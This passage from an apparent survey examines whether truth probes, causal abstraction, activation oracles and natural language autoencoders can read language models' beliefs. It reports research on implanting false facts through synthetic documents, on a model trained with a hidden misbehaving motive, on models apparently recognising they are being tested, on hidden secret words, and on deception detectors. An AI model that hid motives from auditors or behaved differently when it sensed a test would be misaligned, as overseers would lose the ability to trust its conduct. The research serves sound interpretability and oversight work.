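A better way to separate belief from fact is to give a model a false belief. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to teach language models 24 false facts, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Their most successful method was to write tens of thousands of documents that treat the claim as true, including news articles and textbooks, and train the model on them. They compared this with stating the claim in the prompt as convincingly as possible.

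Both methods changed what the networks did. For instance, a network taught the false baking temperature used it when writing code for a smart oven. The methods differed when Slocum and colleagues challenged the claims, by telling the networks that they had been trained on something false and by having another language model argue against the claim over four rounds. Networks given the claim only in the prompt often abandoned it, while those trained on the documents usually kept to it unless it was as implausible as gravity following an inverse cube law.

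Slocum and colleagues then applied truth probes that they had trained on 200 ordinary true and false answers about other subjects. Although the training labels were factual, the probes classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false for most of the claims taught through documents. The main exceptions were the most blatant falsehoods, which the networks were also worst at defending.

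The probes gave similar results for claims that appeared only in the prompt. This is a problem for finding lasting beliefs, because the networks often gave up these claims when challenged. But a probe reads activations, which at best contain the network's current judgement. We cannot determine from the probe whether the network accepted the claim until it was challenged or was only playing along.

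**When the labels oppose the belief.** In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues taught a smaller network 20 false claims and 20 true ones, and also tested it on 20 subjects on which they had taught it nothing. They trained probes to label the taught falsehoods "false", each time leaving out one subject for testing. The probes identified most of the false claims but missed the most plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues warn against concluding that the network secretly knew better, because it may represent the taught claims differently for reasons unrelated to doubt. For example, the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and one probe relied partly on features for how normal a text is.

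The labels also make these results hard to interpret. If a network believes a falsehood, it should represent it as true, so a probe that correctly read the network's beliefs would be marked wrong. Training would instead reward the probe for using any other trace in the network that distinguished the falsehood from true statements. The method can show that such a trace exists, but not that it represents disbelief.

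Sometimes there may be no single belief to find. A network taught the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

### Copies of one model in different worlds

*Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, October 2026) made copies of the same network, Qwen3-32B, believe different things by training them separately on four sets of documents about why people use AI chatbots. The sets described the same 1,625 situations, but each gave a different main motive: helping others, exploiting others, pursuing legitimate personal goals, or just getting a task done.

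They fitted a truth direction to the original network, using statements about cities and Spanish–English translations, with their negations. They then applied it unchanged to all the copies. In each copy, the claims of its own world scored as more true than the claims of the other three worlds. The result also held when the claims were negated.

The facts about chatbot users were the same for every copy, and people have at most one main motive, so a probe that followed the facts would have favoured the same world in every copy. The result is also hard to explain by subject matter or style, because the training documents differed only in the motives they described. This is the clearest evidence so far that a direction fitted to known facts can follow what a network has learned to treat as true.

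It still doesn't distinguish what a network believes from what it has learned people say. The documents presented each motive as an established finding, so a network that only tracked what its sources said could give the same results. Behaviour provides some evidence for belief. The copy trained on exploitative users attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other networks. In a game about trusting another player with money, it sent an average of $0.08 to a person with an exploitative record, but $7.19 to a random device with the same record. It therefore acted on the motives it had read about. But the training documents could have changed the truth direction's readings and the behaviour separately, so their agreement doesn't establish that the network acts on what the direction measures.

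### Four requirements for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for treating an internal representation as a belief. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* requires that what we read from the representation is usually true on subjects where we expect the network to have true beliefs. Probes for simple facts meet this requirement well, and Garg's comparison makes it unlikely that wording explains all of their success. They do less well where the network knows less, as we should expect if they are reading beliefs. Vicidomini's single direction scored 0.938 on common facts and 0.792 on more obscure ones, and the network correctly completed only 32% of a sample of the obscure ones.

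*Coherence* requires the readings to fit together logically and to stay the same when we rephrase a statement. If we can get a reading for each of two statements, we should also be able to get one for both joined by "and". The early probes failed this test on negated statements. Directions from the middle layers now pass it for negation and for simple pairs of facts. But coherence alone is too weak a test, because what most people believe can also be coherent, as the searches without labels had already shown.

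*Uniformity* means that the same method of reading should work across subjects. The evidence for this is mixed. Directions fitted to cities carry over to translations and, in Kumar's experiment, to the motives of chatbot users. They often fail on counting and multi-step arithmetic, and an added question can rotate them by almost 90 degrees. On a mixture of two very different collections of statements, Vicidomini's single direction scored 0.638, while a probe that could use any combination of activations scored 0.841. Herrmann and Levinstein regard uniformity as a practical requirement because it depends on what we know about reading networks. If we learned where a network represents each kind of statement as true or false, we could combine several directions into one reliable method.

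*Use* means that the network should rely on the representation as it would on a belief when it produces text. The experiments on changing activations support this to some extent. However, many of them test only whether the network changes its answer to a question about truth, and altering a representation of the next output word could also change that answer. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest a better test. They would ask the network whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple outside in the rain, then alter its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that it reads as false. If the network now recommends the newspaper, it was using the representation as a belief about umbrellas.

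A network can also use a belief without stating it. When Bob's name leads a network to give a wrong answer, the network may still use the right one. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help a deceiver as much as an honest speaker, though we would have to know what the network is trying to do to predict its answers from its beliefs.

### Does requiring accuracy confuse belief with fact?

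A belief can be false, so it seems wrong to make truth part of the test for having one. If we rejected every probe that disagreed with the facts, we would reject a probe that accurately reported a network's mistaken beliefs. We might even conclude that a network trained entirely on false documents had no beliefs, although it might reason with those falsehoods just as another network does with the truth.

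Herrmann and Levinstein consider requiring *reasonable* beliefs instead, meaning beliefs that the network's evidence supports. A network that its trainers had deceived could still meet this standard. They reject it for ordinary networks because it is much harder to test. Nobody can easily say which falsehoods a system should believe after reading most of the good writing on the internet. They require accuracy mainly because we attribute beliefs to a network partly to explain its success, and true beliefs explain success better than merely reasonable ones. However, they accept that reasonableness may be the better standard for a network trained on specially chosen or invented text, as in the experiments on false facts.

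They also connect accuracy with the work of the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued that we can interpret a stranger only by assuming that most of their beliefs are true. To understand someone who speaks an unknown language, we would start with obvious matters, such as whether it is raining, and assume that they are usually right about these. Once we knew what some of their words meant, we could discover that they were wrong about, say, monetary policy. Likewise, accuracy is required only on subjects where we have good reason to expect the network to be right. It helps us find the representation, which we can then use to look for false beliefs.

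This is a good answer to the objection. Kumar and colleagues in effect followed it when they fitted a direction to claims about cities and translations and then applied it to claims about people's motives. They didn't need to know which of the four worlds was real. But the answer depends on the network representing its mistakes in the same way as the true beliefs we started from.

In the vault example, we could fit a probe to runs in which everyone can see what happens to the diamond, then apply it to a run in which a thief leaves a glass copy. If the probe's direction still tracks what the predictor believes, the answer "safe" would correctly report the predictor's mistake. Otherwise, the probe might answer "safe" because the picture looks right, or because people would say the diamond is safe. Opening the vault would reveal the glass, but it wouldn't tell us whether the predictor had been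 fooled.

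## Does studying a network's inner workings settle what it represents?

We can train a probe without knowing how the network computed its activations or what it does with them. We could instead study how the network computes and identify each state by its role in that computation.

### Matching causes inside and outside

A program that simulates a hurricane stores a number for the air pressure at each place. If we change one of these numbers, the simulated wind and rain later change much as the real wind and rain would if we could change the real pressure. This suggests that a state represents the hurricane if it plays the same causal role in the program as the hurricane does in the world. Demski based two proposals for a reporter on this idea.

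His first proposal is to search the predictor for computations whose causes and effects approximately match those in people's picture of the world. People are often unsure what causes what, so he would average the mismatch over the causal hypotheses they consider possible, giving more weight to the likelier ones.

This can work if the predictor calculates from causes to effects. It fails if the predictor reasons from evidence back to causes, as when it infers a theft from an empty pedestal, because the causal order inside the predictor is then the reverse of the order in the world.

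Demski's second proposal compares what the predictor represents about causes, regardless of the order in which it computes things. People suppose that something had been different, for example that the thief had dropped the key. The reporter changes the predictor's states to represent this and answers further questions from the result, and people judge whether the whole story is plausible. An ordinary human simulator would fail, because every change in the answers has to come from the change to the predictor. But a bad reporter could write the supposition in a small part of the predictor, read it back, and give the answers people expect. Such a reporter would look suspicious because it would read the same place for every question, but Demski leaves open whether this could be used to fix the problem.

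Even a perfect causal match may not settle what a network represents, because different things can have the same structure, as the vaults in London and Geneva do.

### Testing an algorithm by swapping states

Researchers have developed the idea of matching causes into a theory called *causal abstraction*. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to explain what it takes for a brain or a network to carry out an algorithm. One of their examples is a task that psychologists give to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of pictures and has to say whether the pairs are alike, in that both contain matching pictures or neither does. An obvious algorithm has three steps:

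1. Check whether the first two pictures are the same.
2. Check whether the last two are the same.
3. Answer "yes" if steps 1 and 2 gave the same result.

To claim that a network uses this algorithm, we need an *alignment map*, which specifies where in the activations to find the result of each step. In a network built by hand, the map can be simple. If the numbers x₁ and x₂ stand for the first two pictures, one unit might compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and another max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both are zero exactly when the pictures are the same, so the two units together hold the result of step 1.

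We then test the map by swapping states between inputs. We run the network on one input, the source, and save the activations that supposedly hold the result of step 1. We run it again on another input, the base, replacing those activations with the saved ones. If the map is right, the network should now give the same answer that the algorithm gives when we make the same swap in the algorithm.

| Run | First pair the same? | Second pair the same? | Answer |
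|---|---|---|---|
| Base: two diamonds, then a smile and a frown | yes | no | no |
| Source: a diamond and a square, then two smiles | no | yes | no |
| Base, with the first result taken from the source | no | no | yes |

The network answers "no" to both original inputs, so a "yes" after the swap is good evidence that we have moved only the result of step 1. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of swaps that give the predicted answer.

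In trained networks, the result of a step is usually spread over many units that also carry other information. An alignment map can first convert the activations h into a new list of numbers φ(h) without losing information. We then swap some of the new numbers and convert the list back into activations with the inverse, φ⁻¹. Geiger and colleagues report that no grouping of individual units worked for a network trained on this task, but that a rotation did. A rotation is a linear map, so each new number is a weighted sum of the old ones.

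### Any algorithm can fit any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test becomes useless if we allow any map at all. For any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, some alignment map passes every swap test of this kind. The theorem assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as all finite texts can;
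- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer;
- every layer has some setting of its activations that leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough units, in a suitable order, to assign some to each step of the algorithm;
- the network gives the right answers.

Roughly, if the map is complicated enough, it can identify the network's input from the activations, calculate what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and choose activations that make the rest of the network give that answer. The answer is then computed by the map, and the rest of the network only outputs it.

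This extends an older dispute. Putnam and the philosopher John Searle argued that, on a naive definition, almost any physical object carries out almost any computation. Chalmers replied in the 1990s that the object's parts must also have the right causal relations to one another. The new theorem applies even though the swap test checks causal relations, a kind of requirement that many philosophers expected to solve the problem.

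Sutter and colleagues also trained maps to see whether such results occur in practice. They started with a small network that was over 99% accurate at comparing two pairs. With linear maps, the swap test worked well in the early layers but much less well in the third. With a more powerful, non-linear map, it worked almost perfectly in every layer. A researcher using linear maps might have concluded that the network no longer kept the two comparisons separate in the third layer, but this conclusion depends on the choice of map. A non-linear map also scored over 80% on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about the task.

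They then tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm first records whether the giver is the first or the second person named, then picks the other one. Only the larger models, with 160 million and 410 million weights, learned the task. Yet non-linear maps aligned the algorithm almost perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size, including the smallest, with 31 million weights. The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, but in practice a map could align the algorithm with a network that couldn't.

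In the 410-million-weight model, an eight-layer map worked almost perfectly from the start of training to the end. One- and two-layer maps became perfect only as training progressed, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. So training seems to put the algorithm's variables into a form that is easier to read, though a powerful enough map can find them even in an untrained model.

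So in the vault example, passing a swap test is weak evidence if we searched through very complicated maps, because we could then "find" a variable for whether the diamond is in the vault even in a predictor that had never learned about diamonds.

### Restricting the map

We could allow only linear maps. Geiger and colleagues list many subjects on which researchers have found linear structure in networks, including arithmetic, sentiment and the truth of statements. The truth probes also read truth with weighted sums. A plausible reason for this linear structure is that later layers can easily use information that they can read with a weighted sum. In the experiment with names, the scores of linear maps also followed the model's own ability more closely than the scores of non-linear maps. As of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model in which a variable like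 those in the algorithms had a non-linear form.

That record is less impressive if most researchers have looked only for linear forms. Small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, don't always store information linearly. Some that were trained to repeat a list of symbols stored each symbol as a direction and its place in the list as an order of magnitude. If a symbol appeared twice, the networks stored both places along the same line, so no linear map could separate them. Linear maps can also be too permissive. Sutter and colleagues found that such maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task itself. The researchers lean towards the linear view for the language model they studied, but admit that they can't justify this formally.

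A better restriction may be that the map must work on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on some names and tested it on others, it failed. That failure would be a good reason to reject a map that had only memorised what to do with "Juana" and "Kristi".

Geiger and colleagues develop this into a reply to the theorem. They accept that every such network carries out every such algorithm if we allow any map, but they deny that all these claims are explanatory. If a child uses the three-step algorithm on shapes and faces, we can predict that she will also succeed with arrows, provided she can tell "up" from "down". A map made up to fit the shapes and faces gives no reason to expect this. They cite a study in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models would handle altered versions of a task, such as prices in a different currency.

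This is a good standard for choosing between explanations, but it doesn't fully settle what a state represents. Geiger and colleagues assume that the inputs and outputs have meanings. The result of step 2 means "the faces have the same expression" only because the last two inputs stand for faces. If those inputs stood for arrows, the same state with the same causes and effects would mean "the arrows point the same way".

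Another difficulty is that causal fit alone doesn't establish when a network has made a mistake. Suppose a network follows the three-step algorithm except that it treats one particular pair of different faces as the same. A modified algorithm with this exception built in fits the network perfectly, and under that algorithm there is no mistake. To say that the network misrepresents those faces, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm even though it fits less well. Similarly, if one of the predictor's states responds to diamonds and a few glass copies, the best causal fit is "diamond or one of these copies". Lewis's preference for eligible referents would favour "diamond", but that preference doesn't come from the swap tests.

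### Experts as teachers

We might avoid having to state the right restriction by relying on the judgement of interpretability experts. An expert would study a specified part of the predictor with every available tool and say what it represents, and the reporter would be trained to give the same answer when asked about that part. Training would start with small parts and work up to larger ones, in the hope that the reporter learns the experts' methods well enough to answer questions about the diamond.

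*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an example of such expert work. Researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They traced features that seemed to stand for Texas. When they replaced these with features for California, the answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". If their interpretation of the features had been wrong, the answer probably would not have changed this way.

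The proposal's main advantage is that the labels depend on the predictor's states. A perfect photo over the lens fools anyone who watches the video, but an expert might find the part of the predictor that represents the photo. However, the reporter will learn the experts' predictable mistakes, as it would with any teacher. The experts' labels also depend on which maps they consider reasonable. Such labels are scarce because tracing a single answer takes a lot of work. We would need the reporter most for large, unfamiliar structures that no expert has yet understood.

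### Networks that answer questions about activations

Researchers have instead trained networks to interpret activations using labels that are much easier to produce. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) start with a copy of the language model they are studying. They insert activations from the original model into the copy and train it to answer questions in English about them. They used about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions a model had received, yes/no questions about a text, and requests to predict the words just before or after the activations.

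In each case the label comes from the text, because nobody has worked out what the activations represent. An oracle could therefore do well by reconstructing the text from the activations and answering from that, which is called *text inversion*. Some of the yes/no questions ask whether a statement is true, so an oracle could also learn to report common opinion, as a truth probe could.

To test for text inversion, Karvonen and colleagues trained language models on invented biographies of 100 people, then gave them a prompt containing only a person's name and asked the oracle for details such as the person's favourite food. The oracle had not been trained on the biographies or on any activations from these models. It answered correctly about 14% of the time for the openly available models, compared with 5% for a copy without oracle training, and 35% of the time for Claude Haiku 3.5. In another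 test, models produced hints about a secret word but never stated it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the models.

These tests are good evidence that an oracle can extract information that is not in the text. But the researchers could check the answers only because they had planted the secrets themselves. The oracle often guesses wrong without indicating doubt, and it does not explain how the network uses the information. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still names text inversion as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

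Later work has studied when to trust an oracle's answer. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways of measuring an oracle's confidence on secret words. The best was to list the possible answers in advance and have the oracle score each one. That would be easy for "in the vault" and "not in the vault", but it wouldn't help with tampering that nobody had thought to list. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that further training on activations from models with secret words can give oracles blind spots for particular concepts, so we can't assume that a concept is absent because the oracle doesn't mention it.

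### Scoring a description by rebuilding the activation

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that doesn't need a correct answer for each activation. One network, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a short English description. A second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and estimates the original activation as ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² small. According to Šekrst and Geld, the reconstructions for three Claude models capture about 60–80% of the variation in the activations, compared with none if the average activation were always used as the estimate.

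Šekrst and Geld object that a description can identify an activation without describing it correctly, much as a passport number identifies a person. In the permutation argument, an extreme case, the verbaliser swaps the words "diamond" and "pedestal" throughout its descriptions and the reconstructor swaps them back. The reconstructed activations would be the same, and so would the score. Two other parts of the training discourage such a swap. Both networks first learn from summaries that Claude wrote, and a penalty then keeps the verbaliser's writing close to that style. But Claude wrote the summaries from the text, without seeing the activations, so they connect the words to what the text is about and not directly to what the network represents.

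Evidence suggests that a description can identify an activation without describing it well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Simple linear probes were still better at classifying the same activations.

Changing a description and observing the effect is a stronger test. When Claude was about to write the second line of a couplet, the verbaliser's description included a plan to end the line with "rabbit". The researchers changed this word to "mouse", reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to Claude's activations. The line then ended with "mouse" about half the time. A pair of networks that used each word to mean the other would have failed this test.

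Showing that a state is a belief is harder. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions of Claude's activations suggested it was aware of being tested on 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of conversations with real users. Changing the relevant activations, or making the prompts more realistic, moved this measure in the expected direction. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state that only registered artificial prompts or the benchmark's format would behave in the same way. Chalmers notes that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active both in a system that represents "Kill humans" and in one that represents "Don't kill humans". A verbaliser writes whole sentences, so its description has to express one or the other, but its score doesn't directly depend on whether the description is correct.

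Anthropic acknowledges that the descriptions can be wrong. Researchers can check an invented detail against the text, but claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check. They therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods. The descriptions are still useful for finding things to investigate. In one test, auditors had to discover the hidden motive of a model that Anthropic had trained to misbehave. Without access to the training data, they succeeded 12–15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

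Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built tests with known answers. In one, a language model had to infer when a text was written, or the writer's age or native language. The model was almost always more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. This suggests that the descriptions can reveal information that a model has but can't report when asked.

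In another test, the researchers showed the model 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answer marked by a black square, then one with a wrong answer marked. If the model chose that wrong answer, they removed the mark to see whether the model would still choose it. A judge then tried to tell from a description of the model's activations whether the mark had caused the choice. Scores on this test stopped improving after 100 rounds of training, and none of their changes to the method helped. The researchers suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

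Scores on two of the tests, about historical period and the methods behind mathematical answers, rose early in training and then fell, while the reconstructions kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing note that a verbaliser can score well just by repeating the text that produced the activation. With more training, details that help rebuild the activation may replace those an auditor wants.

We could use the same kind of intervention to test a description of the vault's predictor. Suppose the predicted video has a photo covering the lens for an hour and then falling off, and we describe the predictor's state as "the diamond is on the pedestal". We change "on the pedestal" to "gone" and add the resulting difference to the predictor's activations. If the state represents the diamond, the predicted video should stay the same until the photo falls and then show an empty pedestal. If it represents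 a patch in the picture, the diamond should disappear from the video at once. This could rule out the picture dictionary, but not a dictionary that doesn't distinguish diamonds from perfect glass copies.

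## When does behaviour justify attributing a belief to a language model?

We need to see inside a network to swap its states or describe its activations. We can't see inside other people this way, yet we attribute beliefs to them all the time from what they say and do. Perhaps we could do the same with a language model, and leave open how its activations encode whatever it believes.

### Interpreting a stranger

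Philosophers have studied the hardest case, in which the interpreter starts out knowing nothing about a stranger's language or beliefs. W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears someone call out "Gavagai!" as a rabbit runs past. The linguist would naturally guess that this means "There's a rabbit!", but it could mean "There's a ghost!" if the speaker thinks rabbits are ghosts. Donald Davidson called the linguist's task *radical interpretation*. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains, he held that whether someone accepts a sentence depends on both what it means and what they believe. The linguist observes only whether the speaker accepts the sentence, and has to work out both the meaning and the belief from that.

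Davidson's solution is the *principle of charity*. The linguist assumes that the stranger's beliefs mostly fit together logically, and that he believes roughly what she would believe in his place. She can see the rabbit, so she assumes he believes there is one, and she can then work out what "Gavagai!" means. She may still attribute a false belief to him if that makes better sense of him, given what she knows about his life. She is more likely to do this with his theories about the distant past than with his beliefs about rabbits in plain view.

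Factual truth therefore plays a part in attributing beliefs, as it did in Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy requirement. But it would be a mistake to count as many of a speaker's sentences as possible as true. Henry Jackman traces the principle of charity to N. L. Wilson's rule that a name refers to whichever individual makes the largest number of the speaker's statements true. If we applied this rule to all the words of a teacher who is sometimes fooled, we would choose the picture dictionary, because it makes all the teacher's answers true.

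Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, left more room for error. He imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including what happens inside his head, and asked how those facts determine what Karl believes, desires and means. (Davidson's interpreter has only Karl's behaviour to go on.) Lewis proposed six principles:

- *Charity.* Some common method of learning should lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly his. Something similar should hold for his desires.
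- *Rationalization.* Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Ideally, each action should have the highest expected utility, which is the value he places on each possible outcome, weighted by how probable he thinks it is.
- *Truthfulness.* Karl and the people he talks to should normally try to speak truly, and expect this of each other.
- *Generativity.* Reasonably simple rules should determine what his sentences mean.
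- *Manifestation.* What he says should normally reveal his beliefs, unless he has a reason to hide them.
- *Triangle.* His beliefs should be the same whether we express them in his language or in ours.

By Lewis's kind of charity, the vault's predictor is mistaken in the run with the glass copy, because anyone who had learned only from that camera would make the same mistake. If we simply credited it with as many true beliefs as possible, we might conclude that it knew about the glass. In the run with a photo over the lens, the predictor has information about the actions that led to this, so we might credit it with believing that the diamond is gone. But to do this we have to know what that information supports. Charity is least useful in the complicated runs, where we most need a reporter, because people can't follow the actions in them.

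### Is being interpretable enough?

*Interpretationism* holds that if we can successfully interpret a system as having certain beliefs and desires, it has them. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) quote Daniel Dennett's view that a system whose behaviour we can predict well in this way "is in the fullest sense of the word a believer". A closely related view, dispositionalism, defines beliefs by what they dispose a system to do. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker says that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if it and your other beliefs were true. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if your beliefs were true. Each definition depends on the other, so we have to work out beliefs and desires together.

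Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply these views to a 2023 experiment in which a language model controlled characters in a simulated town. The program kept a written record of each character's memories and goals. One character, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident and asked what activities they would like. Its many conversations would seem unrelated if we didn't mention the party.

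Dennett argues that a system has beliefs only if attributing them explains its behaviour better than treating it as a physical object or a designed device does. By this standard, a thermometer doesn't believe that it is cold, because we gain nothing by attributing that belief to it. But the party is much harder to explain without mentioning a goal.

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They start from ordinary observations, such as that it answers questions, and infer that it has a whole network of attitudes. They reject the reply that ChatGPT is "just" a program of some kind, a reply that works only if programs of that kind cannot have beliefs.

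*Representationalists*, by contrast, hold that a believer must have the right kind of internal state. Their view is easiest to support with an extreme case devised by the philosopher Ned Block. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe a version in which a system stores a language model's responses to many inputs and looks up the answer. On those inputs it behaves exactly like the language model, but it has no internal state that represents what the answers are about. Many people would say it has no beliefs, however easily we could interpret it.

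Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, require both internal representations and dispositions to act for belief. They argue that language models satisfy key conditions from several theories of representation, but find the evidence about action less decisive, partly because a model's outputs may not be stable enough to explain by its goals. Eric Schwitzgebel also counts dispositions to have conscious experiences as part of belief. On his account, a system with the right behaviour and reasoning but no experiences would be a borderline case of belief.

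Others deny that current language models have beliefs. Shanahan (2024), in *Talking about Large Language Models*, warns that conversation with a language model can create the illusion of a thinking creature, although such systems are fundamentally unlike us. People may then expect human-level performance on tasks where the system can't provide it. This risk is a good reason to test each prediction based on an attributed belief, but it doesn't show that all such predictions will fail.

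These disagreements affect whether we can read beliefs from a network's states. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who take an interpretationist view, point out that a chess program might often make a certain kind of attack without having any internal feature for it, because it finds each move by a separate search. Likewise, we might correctly predict a network's behaviour by attributing a belief to it, yet find no internal state for a reporter's dictionary to pair with our words. If belief requires an internal representation, then every belief has a representation we could find, but we can't establish from behaviour alone that a network has a belief.

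### Chalmers's proposal

Chalmers wants to use both kinds of evidence. He proposes *thought logging*, in which a system takes in facts about an AI system's computation and relevant facts about its environment, and records the AI system's most important attitudes. A log for a chess program might record that it has the goal of winning, assigns an 80% probability to the proposition that moving its queen to a certain square will win, and therefore has the goal of making that move. Ideally, the log would also show which attitudes were the reasons for others and which mechanisms produced them.

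In principle, we could predict everything a network does from its weights and inputs, without mentioning beliefs or goals. Chalmers argues that such a prediction would be very hard for people to understand, and would leave out both why the system acted as it did and the patterns that hold across many different calculations. He accepts that "belief" and "desire" may be crude categories for AI systems and that we may need to replace them with better ones. But he expects any useful replacement to obey some version of the principle that a system with a goal does what it believes will achieve it.

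Another objection is that language models are too unreliable to have beliefs. Chalmers replies that when a model always gives the same wrong answer to a question, this suggests a false belief. When the answer changes with the wording of the prompt, he says, the model may be making different judgements at different times without having a stable belief, which he compares to what Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing" in people. Others object that models learn to predict words rather than to value the truth. Chalmers answers that developers also reward true answers in later training, and that a model may need mostly true beliefs to predict words well.

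Nobody has a complete theory of which computational facts determine which attitudes, so we can't yet build the full log of a model's attitudes. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that such a project needs behavioural evidence to succeed. To check an entry in the log, we have to know how a system with that belief would behave.

### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

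Smolin and Wilder made this question precise in September 2026. They asked whether a single degree of belief could predict what a language model would do when someone asked it about the same case in 16 different ways. They used 500 cases from each of three domains:

- *Kidney disease.* The model read a profile of a patient from a US health survey and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease.
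- *Werewolf.* In this game, players with secret roles try to work out which of them are werewolves. The model read what one player knew and judged whether another player was a werewolf.
- *Social science.* The model read about two conditions in an experiment and judged whether the first would produce a higher average result than the second.

For each case, three of the prompts asked how likely the event was, either as a number or as a choice between five options. Another asked for a simple decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 asked for decisions in three framings, with four versions of each. For example, one prompt told the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 10%. Another offered a bet that would gain 9 points if the patient had the disease and lose 1 point otherwise. A third stated that failing to screen a sick patient was nine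 times as bad as screening a healthy one. If the probability is p, the bet's expected gain is 9p − (1 − p) = 10p − 1, which is positive when p is above 10%. Someone who wanted only to maximise expected points or minimise expected harm would therefore use the same threshold in all three framings.

Smolin and Wilder assumed that a hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind the 16 answers to each case. They interpret it as the model's degree of belief that the patient has the disease, or that the corresponding event holds in the other domains. Once z is fixed, they treat the answers as independent, so z has to account for anything that links them. For a yes/no decision j, the chance of "yes" follows the formula

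logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), where βⱼ > 0 and logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)).

The model is equally likely to say yes or no when logit(z) = −αⱼ/βⱼ, and βⱼ determines how sharply its behaviour changes around that point. Suppose α = 2.2 and β = 1, which puts the threshold at about 10%. The chance of "yes" is then about 32% when z is 0.05 and 79% when z is 0.3. If α = 8.8 and β = 4, the threshold is the same, but the chances are about 5% and nearly 100%. When a prompt asks for a numerical probability, the answer follows a Beta distribution,

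aⱼ | z ~ Beta(zφ, (1 − z)φ),

which has an average of z and less spread the larger φ is. This ties the scale of z to the probabilities that the model reports. The five-option answers follow a rule similar to the one for decisions.

The rules linking a supposed belief z to behaviour need restrictions, because without them a single number can encode any behaviour. We could write a model's 13 decisions as a string of ones and zeros and use them as the binary digits of z. The rule for each decision would then read the corresponding digit. This would reproduce any set of decisions, but z would have nothing to do with belief. An interpretation that can assign anything to any word has the same problem, as does an alignment map that does all the computation itself.

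Requiring βⱼ to be positive rules out this trick, because a higher z must then always make "yes" more likely. Suppose a model recommended screening for patients with a 10% or 90% chance of disease but not for those with a 50% chance. An unrestricted rule might predict its choices perfectly, but we couldn't explain them by a degree of belief and a steady preference for screening the sick. The restriction comes from decision theory and plays the role of Lewis's principle of rationalization.

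**Predicting the other answers.** Smolin and Wilder estimated the rules from one set of cases. For new cases, they inferred z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict others. They predicted the 13 decisions from the three answers about likelihood, and vice versa. They tested nine language models, including the small Gemma 3 4B and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked 80–95% of pairs of answers in the right order, where guessing would get 50%, and accounted for 60–90% of the variation. Predictions were much less accurate for less capable models, which were still more likely to say "yes" as z rose, but only weakly and noisily. Stronger models behaved more as if they had a sharp threshold. Using a second hidden number, or more flexible rising curves, made no detectable difference.

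**Transfer to new framings and domains.** In the main test, each decision had its own α and β, so a model could consistently use a threshold of 30% when the prompt told it to use 10%. A stricter version used the threshold τⱼ from the prompt:

logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τⱼ)],

with the same α and β for all the framings. Smolin and Wilder estimated these from two framings and tested them on the third, then did the same with domains, and finally changed both at once. For the most capable models, the ranking scores stayed close to 1, and the predictions accounted for roughly 60–80% of the variation. Less capable models were much harder to predict in the new settings than in the original test. This is good evidence that the capable models' answers share a structure that goes beyond the wording of particular prompts.

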